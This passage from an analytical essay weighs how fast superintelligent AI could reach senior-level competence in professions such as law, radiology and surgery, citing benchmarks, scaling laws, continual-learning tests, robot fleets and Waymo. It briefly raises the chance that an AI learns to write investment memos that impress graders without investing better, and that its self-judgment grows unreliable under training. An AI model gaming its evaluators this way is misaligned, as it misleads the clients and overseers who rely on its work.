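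Breast screening gives better evidence, because researchers have compared results with and without AI. The Swedish MASAI trial, whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, followed more than 100,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each scan, which is normal practice in Europe. For the other half, AI first estimated the risk of cancer, and usually only the riskiest scans went to two radiologists. With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers while doing 44% fewer readings, and about 12% fewer cancers came to light between screenings.

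So AI is already very useful in one common kind of radiology. The trial doesn't show how well AI would do alone, though, because at least one radiologist still looked at every scan. Since 2022, European rules have allowed one AI system, Oxipit's ChestLink, to report on chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only when it is highly confident that the X-ray is normal.

General-purpose models may be catching up on the rest. In *Radiology's Last Exam* (2025), Suvrankar Datta and colleagues tested them on 50 difficult cases across several types of scan. Specialists got 83% right, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. Two months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%. After a year of progress at that pace, specialists may no longer be ahead on such cases.

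AI first matched radiologists on a single finding in 2017, and nine years later people still do the whole job. This shows the risk of judging a profession by one of its tasks. But the nine years don't measure the competence gap, because nobody had a superintelligent AI in 2017, and a network trained only to read chest X-rays couldn't have reasoned about why its results got worse in another hospital.

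### Surgeons and electricians

For the two manual jobs, tests of general-purpose robots are the nearest substitute for tests of the work itself. The robot-evaluation company Playground tracks five sets of robot tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in three months, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Precision tasks, which matter most for surgery, showed no measurable progress over that year but then improved rapidly too.

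The two best systems are now general language models, which outperform every system designed specifically to control robots. This is some evidence that intelligence developed on text and code can help with physical work. But robots are still slow and can't do most of the real-robot tasks that Playground tracks. An 80% success rate would also be far too low for a robot to start on the roughly 250 operations that a human surgeon needs to learn prostate removal.

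### What a work test leaves out

Mertens and colleagues had to put everything the AI needed into the question, and they say their tests therefore miss work involving repeated contact with other people. This favours the AI, because a real new employee wouldn't be handed all that information. A chief executive's hardest problem may be that three departments give different accounts of why sales fell, and the person who knows the truth won't put it in writing. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania makes a related point in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He calls the newest AI "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but using a computer is only one part of most jobs.

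ORGWorld tests AI agents on longer stretches of work, using simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow the organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). But a day is too short for an AI to earn a client's trust or learn which colleague's estimates are always too optimistic.

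Graders also judge the work long before its consequences appear. They can recognise a well-argued investment memo, but they don't wait five years to see whether the investment made money. This matters little in professions where experts' judgments are reliable, but a great deal for portfolio managers, because an AI could learn to write memos that impress other managers without getting better at investing.

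The tests can also understate what AI could do. Mertens and colleagues limited answers to 700 words, and the Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for other models. A more basic problem is that most tests compare an AI that is new to the job with a professional who has done it for years. A law firm would want to know how much a new lawyer improved after a few months of corrections, but few tests measure this for AI.

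### Why today's failures may not apply to superintelligent AI

An AI can fail a work test because it reasons badly, can't use the necessary tools, or lacks information that only insiders have. A superintelligent AI wouldn't reason badly and might quickly become able to use the tools. Only missing experience and information would keep it from senior-level competence, but a test score combines all three kinds of failure.

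Many of the failures above look like the first two kinds. GPT-6 Astra could have realised without years of experience at Epoch AI that its own settings had caused the missing answers. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its style when asking for a graphic, but the model didn't learn from them and produced a cluttered chart.

Researchers could separate these causes by giving the AI more information and testing it again. Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI passes 40% of a law firm's tasks, and 70% once it has the firm's files and a senior partner's notes. The 30-point improvement would measure the shortfall due to missing information, some of which a superintelligent AI would probably need too. The remaining 30% of tasks would be failed mostly because of poor reasoning or lack of skill, and we could learn little from them about a superintelligent AI. The tests described here don't include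 such a comparison.

GPT-6 Astra's results, however, are a reason to doubt that the gap will be zero. The model solved almost all of a set of research-level mathematics problems but couldn't produce a single piece of office work that Epoch would accept without revision. If AI companies reach superintelligence mainly by improving their models at mathematics and programming, it could have similar weaknesses in other work.

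How long those weaknesses would last depends partly on why AI has improved so fast at work tests. If Fable 5 got better at designing rings because it became more capable in general, superintelligent AI should need little practice in each new job. If it improved because its developer bought thousands of practice projects in 3D design, as Reed's argument would suggest, every profession might need a similar effort. AI companies could help settle this by publishing, alongside the scores, which kinds of professional work they include in training.

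## Experiments on how much AI learns from little experience

Today's models train on far more material than any person could read or hear. Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which Patel calls "close to a million fold" more.

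His figure for people is about right, since 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day over 18 years comes to 210 million. The ratio is a little high. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times as much as 200 million words, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times as much. Reaching a million times as much would take 200 trillion. A fair range is therefore 50,000 to a million.

That ratio compares two educations from scratch. A superintelligent AI starting at a law firm would already be educated, so the competence gap depends on how much more data it needs to learn one more job. Patel thinks today's AI is inefficient at this too. He points to the data companies Mercor and Surge AI, which advertise for specialists in tasks as narrow as turning old files into polished Word documents, and says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one problem hundreds or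 thousands of times, while a student does it once or twice. However, job advertisements are only evidence of what AI companies choose to buy, which could be much more than a model needs.

### Evolution, the senses and learning in context

Patel answers the objection that people have a head start from evolution by arguing that the human genome is too small to hold much knowledge. It has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it stores at most 750 megabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes. He thinks evolution gave people good settings and goals for their learning algorithm, and that they learn the rest during their lives.

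*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong essay that predates Patel's, gives more weight to what people already know when they start a task. It describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues with a simple video game. People normally finished the game in under two minutes, but they took more than 20 minutes when the researchers disguised the objects so that players could no longer recognise a ladder or a monster. In a similar game, most of these changes had little effect on a software agent that started without such knowledge. So prior knowledge made people at least ten times faster, and probably more, because players of the disguised game could still use their understanding of space and of cause and effect.

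Another objection is that children also see and touch things. According to the LessWrong essay, the optic nerve carries about ten million bits a second from each eye, and the second eye adds perhaps 20% more information. Over the 200 million seconds a child is awake before the age of 12, that comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 15 times the information in a text collection of 40 trillion tokens. Patel answers that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as everyone else. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, makes the same point in a comment on the essay, and adds that a fair comparison should also count the images that leading models train on.

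The reply is convincing for general intelligence. It is weaker for surgeons and radiologists, who rely on years of looking at things.

The LessWrong essay also notes that a leading model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software after reading the manual once. This is much closer to how a new employee learns, but models don't always do it well. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) describes a test of 1,899 tasks that depend on expert-written material models hadn't seen in training. GPT-5.1 scored below 24%, even though it could work out almost all of the requirements from the context it was given. This suggests that in-context learning was unreliable, but several newer generations of models have appeared since, so the result is weaker evidence about current models.

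### Why a larger model is not enough

Larger models learn more from each example. Patel puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses and leading models at about five trillion weights, so AI companies might hope to match human efficiency by building models 20 times larger. A formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper lets us estimate how much that would help:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. Researchers find A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to many training runs.

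Training takes computing power roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed budget, the best combination of size and data is the one at which a 1% increase in either would reduce the loss equally:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At that point A/N^α equals (β/α) × B/D^β, so the part of the loss above E is

(1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large. A/N^α falls to zero, and the data term can grow to fill the space without making the loss any worse. The amount of data needed therefore falls by a factor of

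(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. A model 20 times larger would need about 4.5 times less data. Both reductions are tiny compared with a ratio of 50,000 or more.

The calculation assumes that the company began with the best combination of model size and data. In practice, companies train smaller models on extra data because small models are cheaper to run. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, Patel and Jerry Han estimate that companies use up to 100 times the optimal amount of data for a model's size. At 100 times, the formula gives a saving of about 140-fold instead of 8.5-fold, which would still leave a ratio between 350 and 7,000.

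So companies can't reach human efficiency just by making today's models bigger. But the formula's constants describe one way of training networks, and a better learning algorithm could have different ones. The formula also concerns next-word prediction, at which AI had already overtaken people by 2022, according to the LessWrong essay, so we can't use it to estimate how many trials an AI lawyer would need.

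The LessWrong essay treats size as only one of several causes and also mentions ways to get more out of the same text. Training on the same text four times works almost as well as having four times as much text. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents related to existing ones, then added these to the training material. This produced up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times more real text would have given. Both methods save data by using more computing power, and the essay predicts that most future gains will also require more computing power.

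Byrnes doubts that known methods are enough. He says nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience in virtual worlds and videos, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. In reply, the essay gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That would be a big improvement on today's self-driving cars, but two years is still far more than 30 hours.

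### Better data or better algorithms?

Forecasters usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power it takes each year to reach a given level of ability. Byrnes cites three estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which imply that the computing power needed halves every six to eight months. But a model can reach the same score with less computing power because it learns better or because it was trained on better data. Only better learning would help it with an unfamiliar job, since a cleaner set of mathematics problems, for example, won't help it learn trial law.

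In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that better training data explains most algorithmic progress. He noted that the Chinese model Qwen3 is vastly better than Meta's older Llama 2, though their designs are almost the same. He compared them to two equally gifted children taking an exam, one after years of preparation and the other with none. He proposed training old and new designs on both old and new data to see whether the design or the data made the difference.

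Patel and Han ran a small version of that experiment. They took one publicly known training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten sets of fairly easy questions. In their largest runs, models trained on the 2025 data reached a given score with 12 times less computing power than those trained on the 2019 data. The 2025 recipe reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han put the combined reduction at a factor of 1.57 per year, or about 15 over six years. Multiplying the two separate reductions would give 44, so they overlap.

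Patel and Han caution that their models were tiny. Data quality may matter less for larger models, and some design improvements help only in large runs. A comparison in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) suggests that data still matters at a larger scale. Nvidia trained models of eight billion weights on a trillion tokens each, which takes several thousand times more computing power than Patel and Han's largest runs. The models' average score ranged from 53.2 to 60.1 depending on the text collection. That difference was larger than the gain from the new design the paper tested.

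*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers a different explanation. Most of the innovations it tested helped equally at every scale, but together they reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of ten. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the rest came mainly from switching from an older network design to the Transformer and from better balancing model size and data. In small experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from 6.3 times to 26 times as computing power increased 30-fold. The total saving of over 20,000 times in modern training runs is extrapolated far beyond the sizes anyone tested.

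Epoch AI thinks both explanations are partly right. If so, much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training material and from methods that work best in very large training runs. An AI learning a new profession from a few hundred cases might get little help from either.

### Ways to learn on the job

A tax accountant's AI assistant could keep what it learns in several ways. The simplest is to write notes and look up the relevant ones when it prepares the next return. This takes little computation, but the assistant may leave out a detail that matters later. It could instead keep every return and correction in its context, which loses nothing until the context is full but requires more computation for each answer.

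A developer could also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the work, so that it keeps what it learns without using any context. But this requires good examples or a way to score attempts, and the training can damage older skills.

On-policy self-distillation avoids the need for examples by using the model as its own teacher. Suppose the assistant has spent a day on returns while a partner corrected its mistakes. With the whole day in its context, it now does well on a new return, but a fresh copy would repeat the old mistakes. The developer trains the base model to predict as the experienced one would:

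1. The model, without the day's context, writes an answer for a new return.
2. The same model, with the context, gives its own probabilities for each next token of that answer.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the first model's probabilities closer to the second's.

After many returns, the model should behave as though it remembered the day. If x is the new return, y the model's answer and c the day's context, the quantity to reduce is

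Σₜ KL( p(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ p(· | c, x, y₍<t₎) )

where y₍<t₎ is the answer up to token t, and KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when they are identical. "On-policy" means that the model practises on answers it wrote itself, so it gets corrected on the mistakes it actually makes.

This method can preserve only what the model understood. If the partner changed a deduction without explaining why, and the assistant didn't work out the reason, there is nothing useful to distil. The method also doesn't show how a developer should merge what thousands of copies have learned.

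### Measuring improvement with experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI gets better with practice, using sequences of related problems from six fields, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one sequence, the AI answers 40 questions about a database with confusing labels. Some prices are in cents and others in dollars, and one column is named "vrf". An AI that remembers these quirks needs fewer searches to answer later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the AI has learned becomes wrong.

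A strong model could do well on all this without learning anything. To separate learning from ability, Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its memory and once starting afresh for every problem. The normalised gain is

(score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

So if an AI scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it, it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%. These are some of the results from June 2026:

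| Model and type of memory | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history in context | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, a coding tool that condenses long histories | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| GPT-5.4, automatic retrieval of stored facts | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4, full history in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, its own notes | 18.2% | $31.50 |
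| GPT-5.4, a "playbook" it updates after each problem | 8.6% | $62.80 |

The margins of error are several points, so the order near the top means little, but elaborate memory systems clearly didn't beat keeping everything. The best system improved noticeably at sales forecasting and at tracking radio signals, but barely improved at poker or at estimating patients' survival from inconsistent medical studies. Asawa and colleagues found that systems often kept relying on an early conclusion after feedback had shown it was wrong.

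In late November, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, with a slightly lower top gain of 24.1%. The company, which helped build the test, was still working on measuring human performance on some tasks. Until those results are available, we can't say whether a gain of 25% is poor or close to what a person would manage. The test also leaves out methods that change a model's weights, and its longest sequence has only 120 problems.

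Newer models do better if someone organises their memory well. *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) mixed the same six sequences together and added 97 conversations with bank customers. Out of a maximum of 1, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 without memory, 0.17 with a single history of everything, and 0.46 when a language model sorted its experience into separate memories for different kinds of problem. These scores aren't comparable with the leaderboard because the order was mixed. Philip and colleagues also chose their types of memory while working with the same test, which probably raised the last score. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently learn much more from its experience than it did with a single history.

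Memory can also do harm. *AgentCL*, by Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, measures how much earlier tasks improve an AI's later work in coding, online research and reasoning. It compares ordinary sequences of tasks with sequences built so that part of an earlier solution is useful later. The purpose-built sequences showed more clearly which types of memory helped an AI learn. On ordinary sequences and on new tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the AI worse. This is worrying for real jobs, where nobody arranges the cases so that each prepares you for the next.

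The test closest to professional work is *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which more than 50 experts built around 89 professional roles. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and the AI must pass one to reach the next. With feedback and a second attempt after each failure, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. The feedback and second attempt raised the median across all the systems tested by 5.3 percentage points.

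Those results don't show much learning across levels. An AI with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would clear 46% of the levels and finish 24% of the tasks, almost exactly what the best system did. If later levels are harder, learning could be making up for the extra difficulty, but we can't tell from the totals. The 5.3-point rise also isn't a measure of learning from feedback alone, since a second attempt would help a little even without feedback.

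### How much sample efficiency has improved

The clearest success is in video games. According to the LessWrong essay, EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play. It did badly at games that require long exploration, scoring 100 on one where people score about 70,000. Games also let researchers measure sample efficiency directly. This matters because, as *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) points out, an AI can improve at a game simply by playing more of it when extra rounds are easy to run.

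Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that better algorithms for recognising images mainly reduced the computation needed to reach a given performance, rather than the number of images. For language models, Patel and Han's experiment allows a rough estimate of the data saved. The best amount of training data grows approximately with the square root of computing power, so a recipe that needs 3.7 times less computing power needs about half as many tokens. On this evidence, six years of better recipes roughly doubled sample efficiency in pretraining, which is very little compared with a ratio of at least 50,000, although the gain could be larger in bigger models.

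In-context learning has probably improved much more, but nobody has used the same test to track it over several years. The tests of learning on the job are only months old. The short competence gap that Davidson forecasts in the Forethought paper would require a far bigger improvement than anyone has measured in pretraining.

The LessWrong essay argues, though, that AI could automate jobs quickly even if it always needed 100 times as much data as people do. In the earlier trial lawyer example, a thousand copies got through the 100 trials they needed in about a week. If they needed 10,000 trials, they would take two years, plus the wait for verdicts.

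## Deployed systems that pool experience across many copies

Thousands of copies can make up for slow learning only if they share what they learn. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, imagines AI that takes jobs throughout the economy, learns on the job as people do, and merges what all its copies have learned, so that in effect one AI is learning every job in the world. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thinks the AI might soon become superintelligent even if nobody improved its learning algorithm. At the time, he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a human in any white-collar work.

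An AI that became superintelligent this way would have almost no competence gap, because doing the jobs is how it would have become superintelligent. If an AI instead became superintelligent inside a data centre, as Davidson expects, pooled experience would be one of the main ways for it to catch up.

Kokotajlo replied that he expected human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, because automated AI researchers would speed up the search for better methods. According to *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he expects a crude version first, in which a developer would fine-tune its model every week, and later every day, on data that includes more and more real work.

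### How a lesson gets from one copy to the rest

Suppose a copy at a law firm in Ohio learns something that would help a copy in Oregon. To pass it on, the Ohio copy has to log what it did and the result. A person or an algorithm has to judge whether the lesson is sound. The developer then has to combine it with lessons from thousands of other copies and send them all new weights or a shared store of notes.

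Cursor, which makes a program for writing code, does all this several times a day for one narrow skill. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the company explains how it trains Tab on whether programmers accept the suggestions. Say Cursor wants Tab to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance, p, is above 25%. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. The expected reward for making a suggestion is then

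0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. Releasing a new version and collecting enough data for the next update took Cursor one and a half to two hours. One model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them 28% more often.

Programmers judge Tab's suggestions within seconds, and Cursor doesn't pay them for it. But they may accept an edit that causes a fault months later, so Tab mainly learns which edits programmers like at first glance. A senior engineer also has to know which edits will cause trouble next year, and Tab can learn little about this from its 400 million judgments a day.

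Most jobs don't supply such verdicts, so an AI would often have to judge its own work. Ryan Greenblatt, whose reply to Patel also appears in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly. He says that AI is worse at this, partly because its judgment becomes unreliable once training rewards it for work it rates highly, and that it also learns less from each result. He regards both as differences of degree and says AI is improving at both.

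The simplest way to combine lessons is to average the weights. In federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google described in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017), each device trains its own copy on its own data. A server then computes

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

where wₖ is the weights of copy k, nₖ is the number of examples it learned from and n is the total for all copies. This can fail if the copies have drifted too far apart, because two networks may store the same skill in different weights, and the average of the two may have neither. The developer therefore has to merge them often.

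It could also train one model on all the records. According to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Millidge suggested to Patel that specialised agents might do jobs and return what they learn to a "hive mind" model, which would distil the lessons in batches.

### An experiment with 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tests pooling on physical work. Two-armed robots learned five tabletop tasks. All the robots working on a task shared one policy, the network that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. People first taught the policy by demonstration, which brought its average success rate to 36.3%. They then taught it by taking control when a robot went wrong, which raised the rate to 81.0%.

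After that, people gave no more demonstrations or corrections. The robots improved by a repeated procedure:

1. A robot attempts the task, and an operator marks the attempt as a success or a failure and resets the table.
2. After a failure, the system takes up to three seconds of what the robot sensed shortly before the end.
3. It searches successful attempts by every robot for similar moments and typically picks the ten closest.
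4. The policy practises imitating what the successful robots did at those moments.
5. The fleet receives the updated policy.

| Task | Robots in the largest fleet | Success before pooling | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger and putting away a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Screwing a stool together | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
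| Packing a phone and its accessories | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The researchers measured these rates on two robots that had supplied no training data, so the lessons transferred to other machines of the same model. The policies also beat people operating the robots remotely, by an average of 16.7 percentage points, but that doesn't mean they would beat a skilled packer working by hand.

The gains depended on choosing which experience to learn from. With 16 robots, the phone-packing policy's success rate rose from 79.2% to 86.7%. When the researchers turned off the search for relevant moments and had the policy imitate randomly chosen successful attempts, the rate instead fell to 64.2%. Updating the robots' policy every 100 training steps instead of every 500 also reduced success, to 75.0%.

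Larger fleets generally did better. Increasing the fleet from 16 robots to 96 cut failures in 120 phone-packing tests from 16 to two. Pooling experience from only eight robots left the policy worse than it started at packing phones and assembling stools, perhaps because eight robots didn't encounter enough different problems. Larger fleets also produced more data, because each robot practised for the same length of time, so we can't tell whether 16 robots practising six times as long would have done as well as 96.

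The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 a.m. to 6:30 p.m., with an hour for lunch, and produced 9,834 attempts. It used about 660 robot-hours, so a single robot keeping the same hours would have needed more than 90 days. This is the kind of saving assumed in the trial lawyer example, but the robots' task takes three minutes and has an obvious result.

Pooling experience is harder when tasks vary in length. The robots' attempts took different amounts of time, and the researchers calculate that the fleet would have collected only 33% as many attempts if every update had waited for each robot to finish one. Their system instead learned from whichever attempts had finished. An AI law firm could do the same, but the first cases to finish would be mostly quick settlements, so for the first year or two its copies would learn a lot about clients who settle early but very little about juries.

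### Robotaxis since 2009

Google began the self-driving car project that became Waymo in 2009. By the end of 2010, its cars had driven ten 100-mile routes in California with a person ready to take over. Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in Phoenix about a decade later, in October 2020. Besides a great deal of simulated driving, its cars had by then driven more than 20 million miles on public roads. An average American, driving roughly 13,500 miles a year, would need about 1,500 years to cover that distance.

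The fleet now covers about 50 million driverless miles every three months, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, it would cover those first 20 million miles in five weeks. Waymo couldn't have accumulated miles nearly so fast in 2010, because every car needed a paid human to watch it. Pooling is slowest when an AI has most to learn, since nobody wants thousands of unproven copies deployed. A superintelligent trial lawyer would presumably start out much better at its job than the cars of 2009 were at driving, but clients might still insist on a human lawyer in the room for the first few hundred trials.

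Over 271 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). The company calls this an 82% reduction (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026), which implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,026. For serious crashes, Waymo reports a 95% reduction (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

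An independent study of about 50 million miles also found that Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But these comparisons are with human drivers in general, and a taxi company that wanted a driver with ten years' experience would expect someone better than that.

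Even this much practice left a serious weakness. In November 2026, California regulators called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Human drivers misread construction zones too, but not all in the same way, and nobody takes every human driver off the freeway when some of them do. When cars share a model, a single weakness can stop the whole fleet, though a single correction can also fix the problem in every car.

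Mileage overstates how much a fleet could have learned. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, but nearly half the miles it now drives there are without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Those empty miles still provide experience with traffic, but not with where a passenger with a suitcase wants to get out.

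More copies can't supply information that none of them can sense. The first lesson in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is that the cars need several kinds of sensor, not just cameras. Similarly, AI lawyers can't learn from trial transcripts what the transcripts leave out, however many copies read them.

The decade before Waymo's public service shows that large-scale pooling of experience can take a long time to begin. Like the nine years in radiology, that decade doesn't measure the competence gap.

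### What copies can learn at the same time

Steven Byrnes once imagined making ten copies of an AI with a mind like an eight-year-old's. Each copy spends an hour on a different activity, such as reading a book about trucks, watching a baking programme or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. He asked whether everything they learned could then be combined in a single model that is no worse than one that had done all ten activities in turn.

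Byrnes thought a machine-learning engineer would say yes, because training already combines many examples at once, while a biologist would say no, because brains didn't evolve to merge. A commenter objected that animals have no way to merge their brains, so they provide no evidence about whether their learning algorithms would allow it. Byrnes agreed that parallel experience would help, but said he didn't know whether it could cut 30 years of learning to 15, five or two.

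His reason for doubt is that people have to learn some things in order. You need multiplication before exponentiation, and both long before advanced algebra. Suppose 10% of a 30-year education has to happen in order and copies can divide up the rest perfectly. With C copies, it takes

3 + 27/C years

A thousand copies bring this down to just over three years, and a million copies can't bring it below three. These are years of the learner's own experience, so an AI that thinks faster than people could do the reading and reasoning in much less calendar time. It couldn't speed up a trial, though.

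A superintelligent AI would already have learned the general subjects Byrnes has in mind, so less of its remaining learning might have to happen in order. Questioning a hostile witness and calming a frightened client seem separate enough for different copies to learn at the same time. A chief executive's education is harder to divide. To learn how to repair a failed reorganisation, the AI has to go through one first, and its second decision depends on how the staff reacted to its first.

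### Sourbut and Davidson on research taste

Research taste is a feel for which experiments will be informative. In *You Can't Skip Exploration*, Oliver Sourbut argues that it comes mainly from experience in one field. He says even the best reasoner, with as much general knowledge as everyone else combined, would have to run experiments to find out what it didn't know. Research productivity depends, in his account, on how many experiments you run, how much you learn from each, and how well you choose them, and taste helps you choose. Senior professionals have something similar when they know which document to ask for or which scan to order.

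Sourbut expects copies to have a large advantage here, because they can share observations directly and together could see far more than any human could in a lifetime. But he adds that taste becomes less reliable as a field advances and old intuitions go out of date, especially in a fast-moving field.

Sourbut and Davidson debated this in the comments on one of Davidson's articles. Sourbut wrote that an AI just produced by an intelligence explosion might be very fast and very good at learning, yet no better than a human novice in fields with little data. Davidson agreed that it would be weakest where it had least experience, but expected it to gather more data in under a year than a human expert sees in a lifetime. Sourbut replied that much of this data might not concern the frontier of the field, where taste matters most.

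Davidson answered that human experts have little frontier experience either. If a field needs 1,000 experiments to advance one step, a typical expert might take part in ten of them, while an AI that learns from all its copies would take part in all 1,000. Sourbut pointed out that people also learn from their colleagues' experiments, though some of the knowledge is lost in passing it on. He wasn't sure that a year was too optimistic, and thought it most plausible for software, cybersecurity and perhaps the parts of chemistry and biology that researchers can simulate well.

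I find Davidson's reply persuasive wherever the copies have work to do. When a tax law changes, an accountant with 30 years' experience has seen no more audits under the new rule than a beginner. She might see ten in the next few years, while an AI that worked for thousands of firms could learn from nearly all the audits under that rule. But in Davidson's example the AI takes part in all 1,000 experiments. An AI without access to laboratories or clients would still be at the starting point Sourbut describes.

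### Diminishing returns, confidentiality and local knowledge

Patel himself has doubts about how much pooling would help. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he supposes that each of the first 1,000 AI consultants learns a great deal from its work, the next 1,000 learn less, and the millionth sees almost nothing the others missed. He suspects the gains would follow a power law. If, for example, mistakes were proportional to the number of copies raised to the power −0.3, going from one copy to 1,000 would cut them by 87%, and adding another 1,000 would cut the rest by 19%.

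Returns hadn't yet diminished for the robots packing phones, where six times as many robots had an eighth as many failures. But when the robots depended on human corrections, success levelled off on two of the hardest tasks and fell on another as the fleet grew, possibly because the operators couldn't watch so many robots at once. An AI law firm might have the same problem if its copies all learned from the same few senior partners.

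Confidentiality limits which lessons a developer can pool. A human lawyer can take a general lesson from one divorce to the next without revealing the first client's finances. If a developer trains a shared model on the same case, the lesson and the client's secrets go into the same weights, and language models can sometimes reproduce text from their training. Federated averaging keeps the files on the firm's computers, but the updated weights can still carry traces of them. The developer can hide these traces by adding random noise to each update, but the noise does the most damage to lessons that come from only a few cases, and a senior lawyer is valuable partly for having seen unusual cases.

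Reed thinks the owners of such data have far more power than they realise, and mentions Ukraine as an owner that is already using that power. Some owners have good reason never to share their data. If both sides in a lawsuit used the same AI, each would teach it tactics that the other could use. A portfolio manager who finds a profitable trade loses much of the profit once every copy of the AI makes the same trade. Pooling suits radiologists and electricians much better, since a hospital loses little when another hospital also learns to spot a tumour.

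Some lessons are useful in only one place. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thinks the researcher missed why people are valuable. It isn't worth building one training system for the way a laboratory prepares its slides and another for its next small task, when a person can learn each from a few remarks.

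Cost is part of the problem, because a developer can afford to spend heavily on a lesson that a million copies will use, but not on one that helps a single laboratory. If Catrinescu's assumption is roughly right and 40% of tacit know-how is specific to one firm, pooling can't supply that part directly, but it could help an AI learn it faster. An AI that had started work at 10,000 firms would know what to ask in its first week, whom to ask, and which written procedures people probably ignore.

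### How bad habits spread

A copy can also learn bad habits and pass them on. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, when people corrected only one robot, the policy sometimes did worse on the three harder tasks than it had after the demonstrations alone. The researchers suggest the policy may have adapted too closely to that robot's surroundings and one operator's way of working.

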